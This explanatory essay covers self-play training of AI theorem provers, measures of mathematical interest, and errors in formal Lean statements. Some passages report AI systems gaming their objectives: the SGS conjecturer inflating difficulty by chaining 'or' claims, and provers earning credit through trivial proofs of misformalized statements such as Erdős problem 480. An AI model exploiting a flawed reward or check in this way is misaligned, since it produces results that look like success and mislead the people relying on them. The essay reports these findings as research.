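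Experts disagreed about how much this matters. Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* collected reactions to the *Nature* paper. The computer scientist Ramón López de Mántaras called the step to advanced research a "monumental challenge" and saw no sign that AI would manage it even in the medium term. The mathematician Clara Grima thought the harder part was already done, because olympiad problems demand ingenuity and acquiring more knowledge should be relatively easy for a machine.

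Provers have since made more progress on research problems than López de Mántaras expected. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* reports that another prover, AxiomProver, has solved open research conjectures, and *h1* (2026) compares its own prover with AlphaProof's successor, AlphaProof Nexus, on problems posed by Paul Erdős. But these systems also started from questions people had already asked.

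A prover can be useful in research without building theories. In the 2024 thread, the mathematician Kim Morrison said that people working on a large problem often need a smaller statement and don't know whether it is true. A reliable "yes" from an AI would help even if nobody could follow the proof. The mathematician would still have to think of the smaller statement and see why it mattered.

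## Where new problems come from

AlphaProof practised on formal statements that came from about a million problems written by people. A prover that keeps improving will eventually master most of any fixed collection, so it needs a source of new problems. Premise 3, that practice problems never run out, therefore has to mean that there is an endless supply of provable statements that are just hard enough for the current prover and useful for proving later ones. An endless list of true statements, such as 1 + 1 = 2, 2 + 1 = 3 and so on, is easy to produce but isn't enough, because a prover learns nothing from statements it always proves or never proves, and some of the proofs it does find don't help it prove anything else.

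### Statements of graded difficulty

Unlike a Go program that plays against itself, a prover has no opponent that improves along with it. In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) argued that the main benefit of self-play is an automatic curriculum, a series of tasks that get harder as the learner improves. When a statement is too hard for a prover, the rules of logic don't supply easier ones that lead up to it, so the researchers tried to provide a curriculum by other means.

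One research team wrote a program that combines well-known inequalities, such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, into new ones. One setting, from 0 to 6, controls how deeply the program nests the inequalities. Another, from 0 to 7, controls how complicated the expressions inside them are. The program produced 100 statements for each of the 56 combinations of settings, or 5,600 in total, all without proofs. The model being trained also received 100 fairly easy examples with proofs.

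Polu and colleagues ran expert iteration on these statements together with Mathlib's theorems, and compared it with repeated attempts by a model they did not retrain. Expert iteration proved only 6 of the 800 statements at the deepest level of nesting, and the other model proved none. The training data contained no human proofs of inequalities that deep, so the model must have learned to prove them by first proving easier ones.

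The result was weaker for problems written by people. Polu and colleagues translated 327 textbook and competition problems into Lean by hand, and the model proved only 100 of them. They suspected that the gaps in difficulty between the problems were too wide. With expert iteration on Mathlib alone, the model proved 35.2% of the miniF2F test problems, given 64 attempts at each. Adding the inequalities and the hand-translated problems raised this to 36.6%, or about three more problems, and used more computing.

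"Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning" concluded that continuous self-improvement might reduce to generating suitable sets of statements, but its own generator could produce only inequalities. Later researchers trained a model to invent the problems and called it a conjecturer, since a conjecture is a statement that has been proposed but not yet proved.

### Minimo: starting from the axioms

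Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, describe Minimo, a system that starts with no mathematics beyond the axioms of a subject. They tested it on propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if"), arithmetic and group theory. Its language model begins with random parameters and works in a small proof assistant called Peano instead of Lean. Each round has four steps:

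1. The model receives a difficulty level and writes conjectures, 200 in each round. The software blocks any token that would make a statement ungrammatical, so even the untrained model writes well-formed statements.
2. The same model guides a tree search for a proof of each conjecture.
3. Each proved statement gets a label based on how unlikely the model was to write its proof. The least likely tenth are "hard", the most likely half are "trivial", and the rest are "easy".
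4. The model trains on the proofs and on the labelled statements.

The conjecturer learns to produce hard statements by imitating those that have just turned out to be hard, without a separate reward. The standard for what counts as hard rises as the prover improves.

At first the model could prove only 10 to 20% of its conjectures, so Minimo also learns from failures, using a technique called hindsight relabelling. Suppose it conjectures that 2 + 1 = 0. The search can't prove this, but while trying it may derive 2 + 1 = 3, and Minimo records that as a theorem with a proof. Without relabelling, the conjecturer ended up proposing only easy statements.

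Over five rounds, the average proof of a new conjecture in group theory grew from 2.67 steps to 5. Minimo also got better at proving theorems it had never trained on, 35 from a logic textbook by Stephen Kleene and 10 from the Natural Number Game, a Lean tutorial. Only the final version proved that (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1, which requires induction. This is good evidence that training on invented problems can help a prover with theorems people care about, though only at the level of an introductory course. The gains shrank in the last rounds.

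The conjectures themselves were getting worse. In the last round, the group theory conjecture with the longest proof was:

```
if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²)))
```

Here e is the identity element, so multiplying by it changes nothing. Therefore e² is e, and the three e's on the right have no effect. The conclusion reduces to e = (g⁻¹)², which is the premise, so Minimo's nine-step proof shows only that a statement implies itself.

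According to Poesia and colleagues, the easiest way for Minimo to make a harder problem is to write a longer one, because its library is fixed. It can't save a theorem and cite it later, so every proof starts from the axioms.

### STP: variations on known theorems

The Self-play Theorem Prover, or STP (Dong and Ma, 2025), starts from an existing prover and a large collection of human-written problems. Its conjecturer receives a theorem that the prover has already proved, the proof, and one lemma from that proof, and writes a related statement. The prover makes 32 attempts at each new statement and at each unsolved problem in the original collection.

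A conjecture becomes a training example for the conjecturer if it passes several tests:

- The prover succeeds in at least one attempt but in no more than a quarter of them.
- A successful proof uses the lemma, which keeps the conjecture connected to the original theorem.
- The conjecture is not among the 20% with the shortest proofs relative to the length of the statement. This removes statements that are long but not deep.

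STP then gives more weight to conjectures that resemble the unsolved problems, to keep the conjecturer from drifting toward a single topic. The prover trains on correct proofs of any statement it proves in fewer than half of its attempts.

The reason to generate new conjectures is that a prover learns little from hard problems alone. In an experiment with the proof assistant Isabelle, only 131 of 2.5 million attempts at the unsolved problems succeeded, so further expert iteration had almost no effect. The prover succeeded on at least 47% of the generated conjectures.

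In Lean, STP ran for 48 rounds, produced 3.6 million conjectures and attempted 241 million proofs. It solved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook, its main training collection of about 89,000 statements. The previous best was 13.2%, but that came from a different model. The miniF2F test is a better comparison because STP started from the same version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 that DeepSeek trained with GRPO.

| Training | miniF2F test, 128 attempts |
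| --- | --- |
| Starting model | 50.4% |
| DeepSeek's GRPO | 51.6% |
| STP without the benchmarks' validation problems | 57.2% |
| STP with the validation problems | 61.2% |

Some of this gain comes from making many more attempts, since STP's total also includes many more proofs of human-written problems. Dong and Ma isolated the effect of the conjectures in the last stage, where they retrained the starting model on the proofs STP had collected. Including the proofs of generated conjectures improved the miniF2F and ProofNet scores by 2 to 3 points.

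Dong and Ma also published three conjectures from the last round. One started from the sum of an infinite series containing the number √5/4 and replaced that number with a variable, a useful generalisation that a mathematician might well make. Another, which started from the fact that n − 1 divides nᵏ − 1, was that the remainder when you divide xⁿ − 1 by x − 1 is at most 1. This is weaker than the known result that the remainder is always 0. They chose the examples by hand, so the examples don't show how common either kind is.

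### Self-guided self-play

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), Bailey, Wen and colleagues, again including Dong and Ma, argue that earlier methods stop improving over long runs because the conjecturer learns to exploit its reward. Their system, SGS, has a fixed set of 3,323 target problems, which another AI translated into Lean from collections written by people. For each unsolved target, the conjecturer reads the target and writes a simpler lemma that should help prove it. The prover then makes eight attempts at the lemma.

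The conjecturer's reward is the product of two scores. The first is 0 if every attempt fails or if the lemma is among the easiest 30% in its batch. Otherwise it is 1 minus the success rate, so one success in eight gives 0.875. The second score comes from a language model called the Guide:

```
guide score = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)
```

Relevance to the target runs from 0 to 5. Complexity measures how convoluted the conclusion is, from 0 to 4, and a 3 or 4 makes the whole score 0. Redundancy is 1 if the lemma has premises it doesn't need, and 0 otherwise. The best possible guide score is therefore 8.

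Bailey and colleagues removed parts of the system to see what each one did:

| Version | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Full system | Steady progress, with an estimated limit of 67.1% of the targets |
| No Guide | Estimated limit of 65.5%, and conjectures became long and convoluted |
| Conjecturer without further training | Better than ordinary reinforcement learning, but the prover soon mastered its problems |
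| Conjecturer that never sees the targets, and no Guide | No better than ordinary reinforcement learning |

Without the Guide, over 80% of the conjectures eventually had conclusions that joined several claims with "or", compared with under 10% of the targets. The conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the normal length. An "or" statement is true if any one of its parts is true, so a conjecturer can probably make one hard to prove by combining a provable claim with several that are not. The prover had more solvable problems to train on than in the full system, but solved fewer targets. However, the difference of 1.6 points is small given that the estimates vary by about 1.1 points.

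The conjecturer in the last row of the table also produced many problems at the right level of difficulty, but they did not help at all with the targets. Difficulty alone is therefore a poor guide to which problems are worth practising.

SGS also shows that the prover can cause a plateau. When Bailey and colleagues trained it with a method related to GRPO, its attempts became so alike that it proved almost every statement either every time or never. The conjecturer then received almost no reward, and the final score was the same as without any generated problems. The researchers avoided this by training the prover only on correct proofs of statements that it proved in at most half of its attempts.

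After about 200 rounds, SGS's 7-billion-parameter prover had solved more of the targets than the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2. But the larger model had only four attempts per problem, or about 13,000 in total, while SGS had used 6.3 million, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. A stronger result is that SGS, in 8 million attempts, solved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that ordinary reinforcement learning had not solved in 4 million. A longer run of the ordinary method might have solved some of these, but it had nearly stopped making progress.

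### Near-duplicates

A conjecturer can also keep producing versions of the same problem. Minimo discards theorems it has already proved, because its search would otherwise keep rediscovering facts such as 0 = 0. SGS gives a relevance score of 0 to a lemma that only renames the target's variables. These rules catch copies, but many slightly different sums are harder to exclude. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) reports that STP's conjectures tend to cluster on particular topics even when the original theorems are varied.

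Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, model theorems as points in a network, with two theorems linked if any prover would have nearly the same chance of proving each. A conjecturer moves from the prover's known theorems to their neighbours. Chen and Li prove that the number of known theorems grows exponentially with the number of rounds of self-play if the network is well connected, meaning that the links leading out of any finite group make up at least a fixed share of all its members' links.

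If the network of theorems is a long chain, a stretch of 100 neighbours has only two links leading out, so progress is slow. If the network branches like a tree, a larger group always has more links leading out, so progress accelerates. Nobody knows whether the theorems that people can state in Lean are more like a chain or a tree.

Exponential growth in the number of theorems proved could still be worthless, since the prover might be learning ever more complicated arithmetic. Chen and Li propose counting every theorem within a few links of one already proved. By this measure, a prover whose six theorems are all in the same cluster has fewer new theorems within reach than one whose six are spread out. They also describe a conjecturer that uses the measure to favour varied problems, but their results are theoretical and they do not train a prover with it.

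### Measuring whether a theorem is interesting

A measure of interest would let a conjecturer aim for something better than difficulty. One approach is to define a theorem as useful if it shortens later proofs. Ota, Osa and Harada (2026), in *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System*, built an agent that starts from three axioms of propositional logic and one rule of inference. Unlike Minimo, it adds theorems to its library and can use them as single steps in later proofs. It chooses them in two stages:

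1. It discards any theorem that is a special case of another. For example, "if A then A" replaces the same statement with "if A then B" in place of A.
2. It ranks the rest by how hard they are to prove again, because saving a hard proof saves the most work.

The agent found tens of thousands of theorems, including some from human-written benchmarks. Language models also proved more theorems when they could use lemmas from the agent's library. But these results are in propositional logic, which is an easy domain because a truth table can in principle settle any statement.

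Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) tried to learn a measure of how interesting a mathematical concept is in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*. Their system, FERMAT, builds new definitions and conjectures from old ones by fixed rules. For instance, it can turn "z times x equals y" into "x divides y" by requiring only that some such z exists. A language model writes short programs that score how interesting each concept is, and the system keeps the programs that lead to the most rediscoveries of well-known concepts. These programs did better than hand-written measures in elementary number theory and finite fields. The method needs a list of known concepts to select the programs, so it is hard to tell whether they would score a good new concept highly.

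In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) tested such measures against mathematicians' choices. Mathlib's contributors mark some theorems as the main results of a file and refer to some by name, such as Fermat's little theorem. The table shows how often each measure ranks one of these above an ordinary theorem from the same field. Guessing would score 50%.

| Measure | Main results | Named theorems |
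| --- | --- | --- |
| How much later theorems use it | 58.1% | 63.4% |
| Length of proof relative to statement | 68.5% | 69.3% |
| Height of the tower of earlier results beneath it | 72.5% | 70.8% |
| A language model's opinion of the statement | 75.9% | 76.7% |
| All features available once it has a proof | 78.3% | 83.0% |
| These features and the language model together | 81.3% | 84.4% |

The combination works much better than any single measure. Later use is the weakest measure, probably because mathematicians often cite routine lemmas that aren't main results.

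Two theorems that Minimo proved show how these measures can go wrong. One is the dull group theory statement with the three superfluous e's, and the other is a more fruitful theorem, (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1, which is a standard step in proving that n + m = m + n.

Difficulty doesn't distinguish the dull theorem from the fruitful one. Each extra e at the front of the dull theorem adds a step to its proof, so a conjecturer can make it arbitrarily hard. The length of the proof relative to the statement is a better measure, because each extra e also lengthens the statement. The fruitful theorem has a short statement, but its proof needs an induction.

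Ota and colleagues' first test would remove the dull theorem if the library contained the more general "if e = x, then e² = e(e(ex))". But it would keep the general version, which is just as dull, and the second test might even favour that version for having a long proof.

The SGS Guide would probably give the dull theorem 3 points because its conclusion is one simple equation and it has no unnecessary premises. The fruitful theorem would get the same 3 points, plus up to 5 for relevance if the target were n + m = m + n. With a target from geometry, its advantage would shrink to about 1 point. So the Guide's scores distinguish fruitful theorems from dull ones mainly when someone has already chosen a good target.

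Gangloff's combined measure doesn't need a target and would probably rank the fruitful theorem higher. But human contributors had already judged every theorem in his Mathlib test worth including. A conjecturer trained against the measure would write millions of statements unlike anything in Mathlib. It would be rewarded for finding weaknesses in the measure, just as the SGS conjecturer found one in its own reward by using "or".

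### How much still depends on human problems

The systems that use the least human mathematics, Minimo and the agent built by Ota and colleagues, started from axioms and have so far reached only elementary theorems. STP and SGS reached competition problems, but they started from provers trained on human mathematics and used human problems to decide what to practise. Bailey and colleagues also shaped the SGS Guide by reading generated problems and adjusting its instructions whenever they noticed a new kind of flaw. They expect that a fixed Guide will not be enough for the hardest problems.

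A small number of human-written problems can support a lot of useful training. SGS kept improving for about 200 rounds on 3,323 targets, and STP's conjectures helped with benchmark problems outside its training set. Generated problems can be good practice without being interesting in themselves.

Some apparent plateaus may also be misleading. Dong and Ma examined 20 of the LeanWorkbook statements that STP had failed to prove and found that 13 were unprovable, often because the original problem left out an assumption. They estimated that a perfect prover would solve between 38.7% and 68.5% of the collection. STP's 28.5% is therefore between two-fifths and three-quarters of what is possible. The estimated limit of 67.1% for SGS could have a similar cause, since its researchers relied partly on a language model to remove impossible targets.

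The evidence is thinner for research mathematics. *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (2025) describes a loop that writes and proves conjectures. The loop rediscovered a research-level theorem, but the paper leaves deeper conjectures to future work. In *From Solvers to Research*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) still list generating conjectures and concepts among the field's five priorities.

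Mathematicians have left plenty of hard problems for provers to try. *OEIS Open* (2026) tested AI agents on 492 open conjectures about sequences of whole numbers. With a budget of $50 per conjecture, a simple agent resolved 147. The paper estimates that the best current models would resolve about 216 with a budget of $200 per conjecture, which would still leave more than half open. A prover that keeps failing at these conjectures needs easier problems that lead toward them, and Polu and colleagues found in 2022 that such problems were lacking.

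## When the formal statement says the wrong thing

Some of the problems that provers never solve are impossible because their formal statements contain mistakes. A mistake can also make a hard problem easy. Lean's kernel doesn't catch either kind of mistake because it only checks that a proof establishes the formal statement. Comparator matches the prover's theorem against a trusted copy, which doesn't help if the trusted copy contains the mistake. A correct proof can then pass every check without solving the intended problem.

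Researchers call such a statement a misformalization, meaning that it differs from the claim its author meant to express.

### Four kinds of error

Contradictory assumptions make any conclusion provable:

```
theorem anything (n : ℕ) (h1 : n < 5) (h2 : 10 < n) : 2 + 2 = 5 := by
  exfalso
  omega
```

The tactic `exfalso` replaces the goal with `False`, which can be proved only if the assumptions conflict. The tactic `omega`, which handles whole-number arithmetic, then proves `False` by showing that no number is both below 5 and above 10. Neither step uses the original conclusion, so the same two lines would prove any statement from the same assumptions, including the Riemann hypothesis.

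Assumptions can also conflict in less obvious ways. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes an example from CombiBench, a collection of combinatorics problems. An early version of one problem expressed "N is the smallest period" by assuming that no smaller number is a period. But shifting by 0 places changes nothing, so 0 always counts as a period and no N could satisfy the assumption.

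A missing assumption makes a claim cover more cases than its author intended. The claim is often false in one of the extra cases, which makes it impossible to prove. Mathematicians make this mistake in ordinary papers too. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) mentions a published theorem whose upper bound contains the logarithm of a number ℓ. The theorem fails when ℓ is 1, because the logarithm is then 0, but the original paper never says that ℓ must be at least 2.

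A formal statement can also omit part of the original problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a benchmark problem that requires proving an inequality and finding when its two sides are equal. The Lean version contains only the inequality, so a prover gets full credit without finding the equality cases.

Finally, a definition in Lean may not behave as a mathematician expects:

```
theorem sub_then_add (n : ℕ) : n - 1 + 1 = n := by
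  sorry
```

This looks obvious, but no proof can replace the `sorry`. The symbol `ℕ` stands for the whole numbers from 0 upward. Subtraction on `ℕ` has to return a member of `ℕ`, so it stops at zero. If n is 0, then n − 1 is 0, and adding 1 gives 1 instead of 0. Lean can prove that the claim fails:

```
example : ¬ ∀ n : ℕ, n - 1 + 1 = n := by
  intro h
  have h0 := h 0
  omega
```

The second line assumes that the claim holds for every n, the third applies it to n = 0, and `omega` finds the contradiction. The claim becomes true with the extra assumption `(h : 0 < n)`, or with the integers `ℤ` in place of `ℕ`. Lean has similar conventions elsewhere, such as defining both 2/0 and the real square root of −1 as 0.

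An unexpected definition can cause any of the other errors. Formal Conjectures, a public collection of Lean statements started by Google DeepMind, defined a polynomial as having odd coefficients if its coefficient of xⁱ is odd for every i. In Lean, x² + x + 1 has a coefficient for every power of x, and those above x² are all 0. Since 0 is even, no polynomial satisfied the definition, and any theorem that assumed one did would have had a contradictory hypothesis.

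### How often it happens

*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found an error in about 40% of the formal statements in miniF2F, the benchmark most provers have been scored on. Most of the problems were also simpler than the originals. Several corrected versions now exist, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out that researchers often don't say which one they used.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper about Google DeepMind's collection of formal statements, reports that 14 of 100 audited statements were unfaithful. The collection has 7,559 statements, from trivial tests to famous open problems, and experts in both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution.

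Browning and colleagues spent ten months writing 50 formal statements by hand, each the main result of a recent paper in a leading journal. They reviewed every statement closely, then had AI models check them, which found errors in 11 of the formalizations. In another 7 cases, the published theorem itself lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one.

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, had GPT-5.2 translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. The model could test its drafts in Lean and search Mathlib. Human reviewers confirmed errors in 54 of the 198 translations that compiled.

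| Statements | Author | Share with errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| miniF2F | People | About 40% |
| Formal Conjectures, sample of 100 | People and AI | 14% |
| 50 theorems from a leading journal, before the AI audit | People | 22% |
| Textbook statements that compiled | GPT-5.2 with tools | At least 27% |

These figures are based on different standards of error, so they can't be used to rank the collections, but they show that careful human authors also make many mistakes. AlphaProof's translator got about 40% of competition problems wrong, roughly the same error rate as miniF2F.

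Some PutnamBench statements also had to be corrected, and *h1* reports that the corrections allowed some provers to solve all 672 problems. One of the corrected problems, from the 2013 competition, was among the last two that h1 had not solved. After the correction, h1 proved it in seven of eight attempts.

*Formal Conjectures* sorts 291 corrected misformalizations by cause:

| Cause | Corrections |
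| --- | --- |
| The author mistranslated the claim, for example by omitting an assumption | 140 |
| Lean's types or operations behaved unexpectedly | 103 |
| The source relied on an unstated convention | 23 |
| The problem changed as people repeated it in the literature | 15 |
| Lean read the notation differently, for example because of a misplaced bracket | 9 |
| The source contained a mathematical error | 1 |

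Browning and colleagues count 511 merged corrections in the same collection, so the total depends on what one counts. Of the 291 errors in the table, 39 (13%) came from the source text, so even a perfectly literal translation would have reproduced them.

### Short disproofs and the Poincaré conjecture

A prover can uncover these mistakes by accident. h1, a system in which a general model works on proofs with feedback from Lean, attempted 236 statements that Formal Conjectures listed as open. It settled eight problems and also produced several short disproofs that depended on errors in the statements.

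The most striking case was the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which is roughly the claim that any smooth four-dimensional space with the same overall shape as a sphere really is a sphere. Mathematicians take for granted that such a space is Hausdorff, meaning that any two points have neighbourhoods that don't overlap. A line with two copies of the point 0 is not Hausdorff, because every neighbourhood of either copy contains the points just beside 0. The Lean statement left out this assumption, so it was false, because some non-Hausdorff spaces have the overall shape of a sphere but are not spheres.

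Other errors were more ordinary. A problem about the smallest triangle formed by a set of points used signed area, which can be negative. Another required a single answer for every N, although the quantity changes with N. Two of the eight problems that h1 settled also had wrong statements at first, and h1 proved them only after its developers corrected the statements.

A short disproof of a famous conjecture is a reason to suspect that the formal statement is wrong, but it doesn't prove there is a mistake. The 2026 counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was quick to verify, and it did disprove the conjecture. *Formal Conjectures* reports that a Lean proof confirmed the counterexample against a statement already in its collection.

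### Erdős problem 124

The mathematician Thomas Bloom collects Paul Erdős's problems on a website. According to Quanta Magazine, Erdős sometimes stated problems ambiguously, and Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each. Problem 124 had an easier version and a harder one.

The problem is about writing numbers as sums of powers. Take the bases 3, 4 and 7, and list all their powers in order, with a separate 1 for each base:

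```
1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49, 64, 81, …
```

The question is whether every sufficiently large number is a sum of entries from this list, using each entry at most once. For example, 14 = 7 + 4 + 3. Erdős asked this for any set of bases d whose fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. Here the fractions are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which add up to exactly 1.

Brown's criterion, a known result, answers the question. If the list starts with 1, and each later entry is at most one more than the sum of all entries before it, then every positive whole number is a sum of entries. For instance, the entries before 49 add up to 69, and their sums cover every number from 1 to 69. With 49 included, the sums cover every number from 1 to 118.

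This argument depends on the 1s, which the harder version of the problem doesn't allow. The list then starts at 3, so Brown's criterion doesn't apply. Erdős stated the problem in three papers but left a key hypothesis out of two of them. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Tao's explanation that the omission made the problem a consequence of Brown's criterion, and that nobody had noticed. In November 2025, Boris Alexeev gave the Lean statement to Harmonic's prover Aristotle, which found a proof within hours.

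The Lean statement had its own mistake, an unintended extra assumption, but *Formal Conjectures* reports that Aristotle's proof did not use it.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues call the episode a misformalization. In a forum discussion with Rute and others, Bloom said instead that the proof was correct and solved a problem Erdős had posed in at least one source. Bloom's account seems more accurate, because the proof did answer a question in Erdős's papers, though not the harder one many people had in mind. Comparing the Lean code with those papers would therefore not have revealed the mismatch.

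Problem 480 is a clearer case of misformalization. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, its Lean statement mistakenly required m rather than n to be nonzero. The mathematician John Baez, correcting an earlier post about AI solutions to Erdős problems, wrote that Aristotle had found a trivial proof by exploiting the error.

### Ways to check a statement

The easiest check is to compile the statement, which catches bad syntax and mismatched types. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of giving a translator Lean's error messages and letting it try again. They counted a statement as faithful if two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10.

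| GPT-5.2 on 227 textbook statements | Without Lean's feedback | With Lean's feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compiled | 54 | 203 |
| Compiled and judged faithful | 45 | 127 |
| Compiled but not judged faithful | 9 | 76 |

Feedback nearly tripled the number of faithful statements, while the number that compiled but failed the faithfulness check rose eightfold. Some repairs make a statement compile by changing its mathematical meaning. In one statement from a version of the translator with more tools, a condition was supposed to restrict how a function transforms every loop in a region. The Lean version never used the loop, so the condition was always true.

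Another approach is to have a second model translate the Lean statement back into ordinary language without seeing the original, then compare its translation with the original. This can reveal a missing assumption, but a fluent translation also hides Lean's special conventions. For example, the false theorem above would be translated as "n minus one plus one equals n", which looks right.

A language model can instead compare the Lean code with the original directly. When Zhang and colleagues' two judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini, both accepted a statement, human reviewers agreed about 96% of the time, but they found that roughly a fifth of the rejected statements were faithful. Using both judges added little protection over using GPT-5.2 alone, because Gemini accepted almost everything that GPT-5.2 accepted.

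Other tests of AI judges gave worse results. Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to look for specific types of error, and it found 91% of them, but only 24% of its warnings were right. *Fyan* (2026) rechecked a test set for such judges under a stricter standard and found that 56 of the 150 statements labelled "consistent" did not qualify. One was false because it left out the assumption that a region is connected. A model asked for a direct judgment accepted 48 of the 56, while a more structured audit rejected 29. A judge can score well against unreliable labels by repeating the labellers' mistakes.

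Proving a new statement equivalent to a trusted one gives a firmer answer. Zhang and colleagues tried this on 183 pairs of statements. The two statements in each pair had the same source, and the judges had accepted both. A program looked for Lean proofs that each statement implied the other, and succeeded for 113 pairs. For the other 70, it is unclear whether the statements differ or the search was too weak. The method also needs a trusted version to compare with, which a newly translated problem doesn't have.

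A quick attempt to prove or disprove a formal statement can reveal errors without a trusted version to compare it with. Google DeepMind regularly runs AlphaProof on Formal Conjectures for this purpose. The collection also contains more than 2,000 small test theorems, many of which check that a new definition gives the expected result in easy cases. Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *OpenFrontiers*, ran Lean's automatic tactics on 200 research-level statements to check that none had a trivial proof or disproof. These attempts catch statements that are obviously false or far too easy, but they miss statements that are slightly weaker than the original and still difficult.

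Researchers still measure the other checks against expert review, but experts miss errors too. During an in-depth review, mathematicians experienced with Lean had missed Browning and colleagues' 11 errors. In one of Zhang and colleagues' audits, pairs of reviewers agreed on only 76 to 91% of cases.

The three reviewers gave one false statement 10, 5 and 2 out of 10. According to the statement, a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. But Lean defines the inverse of a matrix that has no inverse as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets both conditions without containing the identity.

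Combining these checks probably works best, because they miss different errors. People know what a problem is supposed to mean, and AI models can test hundreds of special cases and read every definition.

### Harm in training, benchmarks and discoveries

A formal statement that doesn't match the intended problem is often still a valid training exercise. A prover can learn as much from proving "n² is at least n" as from proving the harder inequality that someone meant to write, and AlphaProof also learned from disproving false statements.

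Training programs keep successful proofs, so they can collect too many proofs of statements that are easy because they are wrong. Suppose a training set has 900 faithful statements and 100 with contradictory assumptions, and the prover solves 5% of the faithful ones and 90% of the contradictory ones. It collects 45 proofs of faithful statements and 90 that only exploit a contradiction, so two-thirds of its new training examples teach it to look for contradictions.

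Training programs can limit the effect of mistranslated statements. GRPO and AlphaProof's matchmaker give little or no weight to statements that the prover always solves. A program can also try to derive `False` from the assumptions alone and discard the statement if it succeeds. The risk is greater when training also rewards the model that writes the statements. If that reward depends on whether the prover succeeds, a mistranslation that makes a problem easier gets a higher reward than a faithful translation.

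Errors in a benchmark's formal statements can raise or lower scores. After Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems that no prover could have solved, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved three of them and another prover solved two. In ProofNet, correcting statements that had been too weak lowered scores. Of the 100 problems in the Formal Conjectures audit, 14 had unfaithful statements. Seven of these were still valid problems at least as hard as the originals, four were unprovable, and three were weaker than intended, so at most three could give a prover undeserved credit.

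If the formal statement of an open problem is wrong, a proof of that statement doesn't settle the problem, however difficult the proof was to find. The maintainers of Formal Conjectures therefore inspect any proof or disproof of an open problem by hand.

It also helps if someone other than the prover's developers wrote the statement before the proof existed, because nobody could have adjusted it to fit the proof. For example, when OpenAI proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down if an outside force acts on the fluid, it used the collection's existing statement of the problem. But a statement written in advance can still be wrong, as the Poincaré example shows.

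### Whether better models solve the problem

Newer models make far fewer translation errors. Zhang and colleagues gave the same textbook statements to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with one attempt each and no tools. GPT-5.2, as judge, accepted 83% of the translations from each model, compared with 21% of its own. It rejected 54 translations that compiled, but a review by two newer models attributed only four of these rejections to translation errors and most of the others to mistakes by the judge.

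One weakness of this evidence is that Claude Opus 5.5, one of the two reviewing models, was judging some of its own work. Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, so some of them may contain errors. The textbooks are also public, so both translators may have seen them in training.

As translators improve, a judge's warnings become less useful. Suppose a judge catches 90% of wrong statements and mistakenly rejects 10% of correct ones. For every 1,000 statements that compile:

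| | Translator wrong 30% of the time | Translator wrong 1% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong statements rejected | 270 | 9 |
| Correct statements rejected | 70 | 99 |
| Wrong statements accepted | 30 | 1 |

With the weaker translator, 79% of the rejected statements contain real errors. With the stronger one, only 8% do, so a person would have to read 108 rejected statements to find nine mistakes. The stronger translator makes far fewer errors, but each one takes more work to find.

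The remaining errors may also be subtler, in which case the judge would catch fewer than 90% of them. Opus's clearest mistake was in a theorem that counts the different groups of a given size (a group is a set with an operation similar to multiplication). Lean used its built-in multiplication of numbers instead of each group's own operation, without any warning. The statement looks right to anyone who doesn't know which operation Lean will use.

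Stronger provers help catch some wrong statements, because they quickly find the trivial proof or short disproof that exposes the error. They help less when a statement is slightly weaker than intended but still hard. Its proof may be long and full of real mathematics, so it doesn't look suspicious, and someone who knows the original problem has to notice the difference.

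## When the library lacks the definitions

Even a perfect translator can't write a faithful formal statement about a concept until someone defines it in Lean, and a prover then needs basic theorems about it. Mathlib can hold provers back in three ways. It may lack the definitions needed to state a problem. It may lack theorems needed to prove a problem that is easy to state. Or it may contain everything relevant in a form that is awkward to use.

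### Stating the Riemann hypothesis

Mathlib once had no definition of the zeta function, which the Riemann hypothesis is about. When the real part of s is greater than 1, the function is a simple sum:

```
ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …
```

The hypothesis is that ζ(s) is 0 only at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at points whose real part is 1/2. The sum doesn't converge at any of these points, so stating the hypothesis requires extending the function to the rest of the complex plane. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe how they built this extension.

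They began with Fourier analysis, which breaks functions into waves, and used it to prove a symmetry of another infinite sum, Jacobi's theta function. An integral then turns the theta function into the zeta function, which gives the extension and an equation relating ζ(s) to ζ(1 − s).

| Part | Lines of Lean |
| --- | --- |
| Fourier analysis | about 1,400 |
| Jacobi's theta function | about 900 |
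| The extension and its equation | about 3,300 |

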